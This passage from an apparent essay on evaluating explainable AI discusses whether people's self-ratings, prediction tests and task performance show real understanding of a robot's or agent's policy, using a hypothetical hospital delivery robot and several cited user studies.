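The raters in the treasure hunt judged a message, and they could see the whole map, so they could check whether the directions led to the treasure. The hospital staff had to judge their own knowledge of sensors whose workings they couldn't see. In Hoffman and colleagues' terms, the treasure-hunt ratings are closer to a measure of an explanation's goodness than of users' satisfaction. A fair equivalent for the delivery robot would be to show people the table of eight states and ask how well the sentence about the battery describes it. The nurse could then see that the sentence leaves out urgency.

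The subject matter may also have helped. Directions are a procedure with an obvious end point, and people judge their knowledge of procedures fairly well. A complete explanation of how a robot detects a standing person is much harder to define.

A third difference is that Zhou and colleagues compared average ratings of messages they had selected to differ in quality. Averages can follow the quality of explanations even if one person's rating is a poor guide to what that person knows. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* found signs of both patterns in one experiment. Its 200 participants learned to predict how a simulated AI would sort line graphs into two classes, with highlighting to show which part of the graph mattered. The highlighting matched the right part exactly for some people and overlapped it by 85%, 70% or 55% for others.

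With perfect highlighting, people predicted 69% of the classifications correctly, and 59% of them agreed that they understood how the AI worked. With 55% overlap, accuracy was 52.5%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing, and 37% agreed. Average ratings were lower when the explanations were worse. For individuals, however, ratings correlated only weakly to moderately with accuracy when the highlighting was perfect (0.28 to 0.43, depending on the item), and in most cases hardly at all when it wasn't. Even with perfect highlighting, ratings were a poor guide to accuracy among people who predicted fewer than 80% of the classifications correctly. These analyses were exploratory, but they suggest that an average rating may help a tester choose between two explanations but not identify which people need more help.

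A direct test would be to ask each treasure hunter, after reading the message but before setting out, how well they knew the way. Comparing that rating with the path the same person took would show whether self-ratings predict how well people follow directions, or whether only ratings by people who can see the map do.

### What ratings are still good for

People's ratings of their own understanding may predict what they will do next, even if they are a poor measure of whether people are right. Gebellí and colleagues expect subjective understanding to affect trust more, and objective understanding to affect how well people and robots perform together, but they have not tested this. They also warn that people who suddenly discover how little they understand may become frustrated and stop using the robot. People who understand more than they think may be less confident than their understanding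 justifies.

In the hospital, ratings and use were correlated at 0.62 on learnable features. Gebellí and colleagues interpret this as use raising ratings, but people who feel they understand a robot may also be more willing to use it. Measuring each person's rating first and their use in the following week would help separate these explanations.

Ratings may also predict who asks for an explanation. *Not All Explanations Are Sought* (2026), a position paper, argues that people who believe they understand a system will skip its explanations. Its example is someone who has used an AI assistant for weeks and assumes they know how it thinks. In the hospital, staff could learn about the sensors by pressing a button marked "explain me more", so anyone who was confident but wrong had little reason to press it. The button might even have added to their overconfidence, since according to *Illusions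 of Understanding in the Sciences*, people may feel they know something because they could easily look it up.

Testers can find out whether people want an explanation by asking them. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) describes a survey in which 33 people rated how surprising a kitchen robot's behaviour was and said whether they wanted the robot to explain it. Adding a prediction question to such a survey would show whether the people who did not want an explanation could predict the robot's behaviour without one.

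Low ratings may be more trustworthy than high ones. Before the tutorial, the hospital staff gave themselves subjective scores of about 0.15 and answered at roughly the level of guessing, so they seem to have known they didn't understand the robot. The nurse, who is sure of her rule, needs the test more than people who say they are confused, because they can get help without taking it.

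## Whether correct prediction shows usable understanding

Tests can reveal mistakes that people's own ratings hide. But a hospital that tests its nurses on the delivery robot wants to know more than whether they can answer questions. It wants to know whether the robot's explanation gave them an understanding they can use on the ward. To get from a good score to that conclusion, the hospital needs three premises:

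1. People who answer correctly about new states understand the policy.
2. The explanation caused their correct answers.
3. The tested states and tasks resemble those they will face.

A good score is compatible with any of these being false, so each needs its own evidence.

### Right answers without the rule

Suppose a trainee memorises the eight-row table from a poster. He answers every forward question correctly, and he can answer the inverse questions too by searching the same rows for the right action.

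None of the eight states is new to him, so premise 1 doesn't strictly apply. The tester can create a new state by leaving a row off the poster. If state 1 is missing (battery low, item urgent, person in path), a trainee who has only memorised the other seven rows must guess, but one who has looked for a rule can work out that the robot should wait. State 2 shows that an urgent item stops the robot from going to charge, and state 5 shows that the robot waits for people even when the item is urgent. The seven rows don't prove this answer, but a rule that gave any other would need an extra condition.

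The tester has to choose carefully which rows to leave out. If the poster left out both states 1 and 2, the other six rows would all fit the nurse's simplified rule. A trainee who reasoned well could arrive at that rule and get states 1 and 2 wrong.

The trainee needs only a memorised table to predict a robot with eight states, but understanding the rule matters when something changes. Suppose technicians announce that the robot will now go to charge only if its path is clear. Someone who knows the rule can work out that in state 3 the robot will wait for the person instead, whereas the trainee knows only that one of his rows is out of date. In *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations*, Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues (2023) argue on similar grounds that asking people to recall facts can't measure understanding, and that it shows when people have to use what they know in an unfamiliar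 situation.

People can also guess well because the robot is sensible, and testing them on new states doesn't solve this problem. A visitor who has never heard of the delivery robot could correctly predict what it will do in all eight states by thinking about what a considerate courier would do. Such a courier wouldn't walk into people or keep a surgeon waiting for blood, and would take a break only when the delivery could wait.

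Inverse questions are much harder to answer correctly by blind guessing. Tossing a coin for each state gives exactly the right set for an action once in 256 attempts, compared with one in three for guessing on a forward question with three options. But the visitor answers by thinking of her courier, who would take a break in states 3 and 4, so she also gets the inverse question about charging right.

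Perhaps she does understand the robot, since she correctly believes it acts sensibly. However, she would give the same answers about a badly designed robot, and the hospital would not find out until the robot did something foolish. The tester can check by including states in which the robot does something a sensible courier would not. If there are none, the tester can build a stranger robot for the test. Gyevnar and Towers point out that researchers can usually change what an agent is rewarded for, and can even give it goals that seem irrational to people. In their example, participants work out the goal of a soldier in a simple game world, and one of the options is to die as soon as possible. Common sense is little help with such an agent, so a good score is better evidence that people learned something about it. The drawback is that nobody will ever work with the strange robot, which weakens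 the case for premise 3.

### Understanding without right answers

People can also understand a robot and still fail the test. For example, the package robot loses 1 point for each action and 3 more for crossing mud. Someone who knows both penalties may still predict the wrong path through a large layout, because finding the best path means comparing dozens of routes, which few people can do in their heads.

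An inverse question can help here. The tester might say that the robot drove through some mud, and ask how many extra actions it would have needed to go round. The answer is at least four, because the robot would have gone round if that had taken only two extra actions, and on a grid the extra actions come in pairs. To answer, people need to know how the robot weighs mud against distance, but they don't have to plan a route.

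To support premise 1, a tester therefore needs correct answers about states that people can't have memorised and where common sense gives the wrong answer. If people fail, the tester also needs to ask a question about the robot's priorities that requires little calculation, to find out whether they misunderstood the robot or just couldn't work out its path.

### A false explanation that passes the test

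The tester can support premise 2 by ruling out leakage and then comparing people who heard the explanation with a control group that didn't. If the first group does better, the explanation probably caused the difference, but it could still be false.

Suppose the hospital sends all urgent items in red boxes. The robot tells staff, "When my battery is low, I go to charge unless I'm carrying a red box," but its policy ignores colour and takes the urgency of each item from the delivery order. Staff who believe the explanation will still get all eight forward questions right, because they know urgent items come in red boxes. They will also get the inverse questions right. If asked when the robot goes to charge, they will say it goes when its battery is low and it isn't carrying a red box, which describes states 3 and 4.

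They go wrong only when colour and urgency come apart. With a low battery and a clear path, the possibilities are:

| Item | Box | What the robot does | What staff expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | red | proceeds | proceeds |
| Routine | plain | goes to charge | goes to charge |
| Routine | red | goes to charge | proceeds (wrong) |
| Urgent | plain | proceeds | goes to charge (wrong) |

The last two rows never occur while everyone packs items correctly, so a tester who describes only normal deliveries won't ask about them. But they are likely to occur once people act on the explanation. For example, a nurse short of clean linen might ask the laundry to send it in a red box, and the robot would take it to the charger.

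In this example premise 2 is true, because the explanation did cause the correct answers, but the premise is too weak to support the conclusion. The tester also needs to know the explanation's *fidelity*, meaning how closely it matches the way the policy chooses. The tester can check this without participants by running the policy on different items and boxes. The action stays the same when a routine item is in a red box instead of a plain one, but it changes when the box stays the same and the item's urgency changes.

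A comprehension test can't replace this check because it compares people's answers with the robot's actions. The true and false explanations lead to the same answers as long as colour and urgency go together. Some false explanations lower people's scores, as the inaccurate highlighting did in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, but only if the error affects the cases in the test.

The fidelity check can't replace the comprehension test either. A printout of the robot's entire program would be perfectly faithful to its policy, but most nurses couldn't use it.

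### Comprehension and enabledness

Premise 3 is about whether people can use at work what they showed in the test. Buschmeier and colleagues distinguish two results of a good explanation. *Comprehension* is knowing that something is the case, and *enabledness* is knowing how to do or decide something. Each can be shallow or deep. In one of their examples, a short program prints a song about 99 bottles, counting down one bottle per verse. Someone with shallow comprehension knows that the program prints the song. Someone with deep comprehension also understands how the countdown stops the program, and may notice that it will print "1 bottles". A person needs only shallow enabledness to make the song start at 77, but needs deep enabledness to fix "1 bottles".

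Buschmeier and colleagues think knowledge and the ability to use it usually develop together, so people rarely have much of one and almost none of the other. But they describe a persistent problem in education called inert knowledge, which people have but don't use. A person may know a lot about spinning wheels, fibres and twist, and still be unable to spin yarn because they have never practised. Others fail to recognise when their knowledge applies.

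That could easily happen with the delivery robot. A nurse who can tell a tester that the robot waits for anyone in its path may find it stopped in a corridor and step into its path to see what's wrong. She knows the rule, but she doesn't connect it with where she is standing.

Forward and inverse questions test some know-how, because people have to apply what they know to a state or an action. But they leave out much of what the nurse has to do on the ward, such as deciding, in the middle of another job, whether to step aside, leave the robot alone or fetch the blood herself.

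Gyevnar and Towers use the word *actionability* for an explanation's ability to change what people do. They suggest measuring it when people look for faults in an agent and when they work alongside one. For teamwork, the measures include how well the team completes its task and how often its members get in each other's way or try to do the same job. It would count as a conflict if the nurse sent for a second unit of blood while the robot was still bringing the first. They also warn that good teamwork doesn't prove an explanation helped, because a team can do well without one.

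### Better predictions without better decisions

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) measured both prediction and use. Participants recruited online estimated the selling prices of New York apartments with the help of a statistical model, but only some could see how the model worked. In two experiments, people who saw a simple, transparent model were better at predicting its output, but no better at noticing when it had made a sizable mistake. For one apartment, people who could see how the model worked gave less accurate final price estimates than those who couldn't (*p* = 0.008).

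This older result is about apartment prices rather than robots, but it is direct evidence that people who can predict a system don't always know when to overrule it. A nurse might correctly predict that the robot will wait for a person in its path, but not notice that it has mistaken a coat stand for a person and will keep waiting.

Three later studies, with software agents and a robot arm, directly tested whether people could use their understanding. None included forward questions, so they can't show whether the people who predict best also act best. They do show how much an explanation's usefulness depends on the task.

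### Finding a faulty agent

In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021), Olson, Khanna and colleagues asked people to find the fault in an agent that played the video game *Space Invaders*. The researchers had trained one agent normally and another with part of the screen hidden, so that it could not see its own ship. The faulty agent still played well enough that its problem was hard to spot.

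The explanations were *counterfactual states*. Each showed a moment in the game next to a version that software had changed slightly so that the agent would act differently. A third picture highlighted the differences. For comparison, another group saw real images from the game. Software searched 25 million recorded steps for moments when the agent acted differently, then picked the one that the agent represented most similarly to the original.

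The 60 participants were not experts in machine learning. They played the game for five minutes and watched a video of each agent. They then said which agent was malfunctioning and whether it was blind to the aliens, the bullets, the ship or the barriers. Next they studied ten explanations for each agent, noting what the agent seemed to focus on. Finally, they saw a chart of their own notes and answered the questions again.

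| Explanation | Chose the faulty agent before | Chose the faulty agent after | Also named the fault before | Also named the fault after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered images | 17 of 30 | 27 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 18 of 30 |
| Real images | 19 of 30 | 14 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 5 of 30 |

The best comparison is between the two groups' final answers, because both groups had a second attempt and a chart of their notes. The difference, 27 to 14, is large (*p* ≈ 0.0003 in an ordinary chi-squared test). A random guess would get both the agent and the fault right one time in eight, so the group that saw real images did little better than chance at naming the fault.

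According to one passage in the paper, both groups became significantly better at choosing the faulty agent. This can't be right for the group that saw real images, because fewer people in that group chose the faulty agent after the explanations than before. The *p*-value given for that group, 0.0009, matches a test for any change in the split between right, wrong and "can't tell" answers. Most of the change came from "can't tell" answers, which rose from two to seven.

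The real images were completely faithful to the game, while the altered ones sometimes had blurred or missing objects. In a separate study, people rated the altered images 4.0 out of 6 for realism and the real ones 5.0. Even so, the real images did worse, probably because they often differed from the original in many ways at once, which made it hard to see which differences affected the agent's action. An image can look slightly wrong and still be faithful to the policy, correctly showing which change would alter the agent's action.

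Olson and colleagues gave participants more help than most users would have. They told participants that one of the two agents had malfunctioning sensors and offered four possible faults. The ship never moved in the altered images for the faulty agent, so an attentive participant could find the fault by noticing this. That diagnosis is useful, but someone could make it without being able to predict the agent's next move.

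### Working out how to prevent a crash

In *ACTER*, Gajcin and Dusparic (2024) asked people how to prevent a failure. Their agent drove a simulated car on a motorway and sometimes crashed. The ACTER software takes the last five actions before a crash and searches for a similar sequence that would have avoided it. It gives priority to sequences that change few actions, change recent ones, and would still work if the other cars behaved differently.

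Sixty people, divided into two groups, each saw ten crashes with explanations. Both groups learned which action the car should have changed, but only one group learned what it should have done instead. Everyone then saw new crashes without explanations and had to find the action to change and a better alternative. A display error spoiled one of the ten test questions.

| | Full explanation | Which action only |
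|---|---|---|
| Found the action to change | 42.59% | 42.22% |
| Prevented the crash | 17.03% | 18.5% |

With 30 people in each group, these percentages correspond to 115 and 114 correct answers out of 270 for finding the action, and 46 and 50 for preventing the crash. People who had seen what the car should have done in ten earlier crashes were not detectably better at solving a new one.

People who received the full explanations performed no better, but they rated the explanations as more useful, detailed and actionable, and were more confident that they understood the agent (*p* = 0.03). Confidence also rose without a gain in performance on some of the questions that Gebellí and colleagues asked hospital staff.

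The study had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether either kind taught people anything. Gajcin and Dusparic suggest that the task may have been too complex for non-experts because it required reasoning about a chain of events instead of a single moment. Both groups found the right action more than twice as often as they prevented the crash. This fits the idea that people can know what went wrong without knowing how to fix it, although the second task may also have been harder to get right by guessing.

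### Teaching a robot arm

In the most recent of the three studies, *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot's explanation was about what it had not yet learned. A real robot arm learns to carry a mug of coffee from demonstrations in which a person guides it by hand. It should keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, and keep away from a laptop and from people. If the demonstrations pass the laptop at many different distances, the robot can't determine whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or just wasn't paying attention to it.

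Twelve people gave the arm further demonstrations after each of three kinds of request. In one, the robot only asked for more demonstrations. In another, it carried out the task as it had learned it so far before asking. In the third, it named what it was uncertain about, such as the distance to the laptop, and Merker and colleagues made sure it always named the right thing. They then measured how much the new demonstrations improved what the robot learned, on a scale where 1 is the difference between the worst and best movements.

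| Request | Change in the robot's performance |
|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.018 |
| After watching the robot | −0.016 |
| After an explanation | +0.021 |

The explanation did significantly better than the other two requests (*p* < 0.001), largely because of how the learning software used the new demonstrations that followed it. The software treated them as informative mainly about the feature the robot had named. When Merker and colleagues turned this weighting off, the change after an explanation fell to −0.017, about the same as for the other requests. When they applied the weighting to all three requests, the differences were no longer significant.

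People demonstrated differently after hearing the explanation. In 23 of 24 tasks, they reported emphasising the feature the robot had named, and they became less consistent about the others. After watching the robot, they reported emphasising the right feature in only 15 of 24 tasks. To benefit from watching, they had to infer from the robot's movement what it had failed to learn, which is similar to answering an inverse question, and many of them got it wrong.

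The study also shows that people can act on an explanation without understanding the policy. A participant who hears that the robot is unsure about the laptop can take more care near the laptop, even if they don't know how the robot chooses its path. That person might score low on a prediction test despite having benefited from the explanation.

### Testing prediction and use together

Premise 3 therefore needs evidence from the same people on both prediction and use. For the delivery robot, the hospital could give nurses forward and inverse questions, then stage a few deliveries during ordinary shifts. In one, the robot would carry urgent blood with a low battery. In another, it would stop because it mistook a parked trolley for a person. An observer would record whether the nurses left the robot alone, cleared its path or sent for more blood. Some nurses should receive no explanation beforehand,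 because people may handle these situations well without one.

If nurses who answered correctly about states 1 and 2 let the robot finish its delivery, and those who answered wrongly sent for more blood, the hospital would have grounds to replace the staged deliveries with the questions. If both groups sent for more blood, the questions would still measure what nurses know about the robot, but the hospital couldn't rely on the answers to predict what nurses will do.
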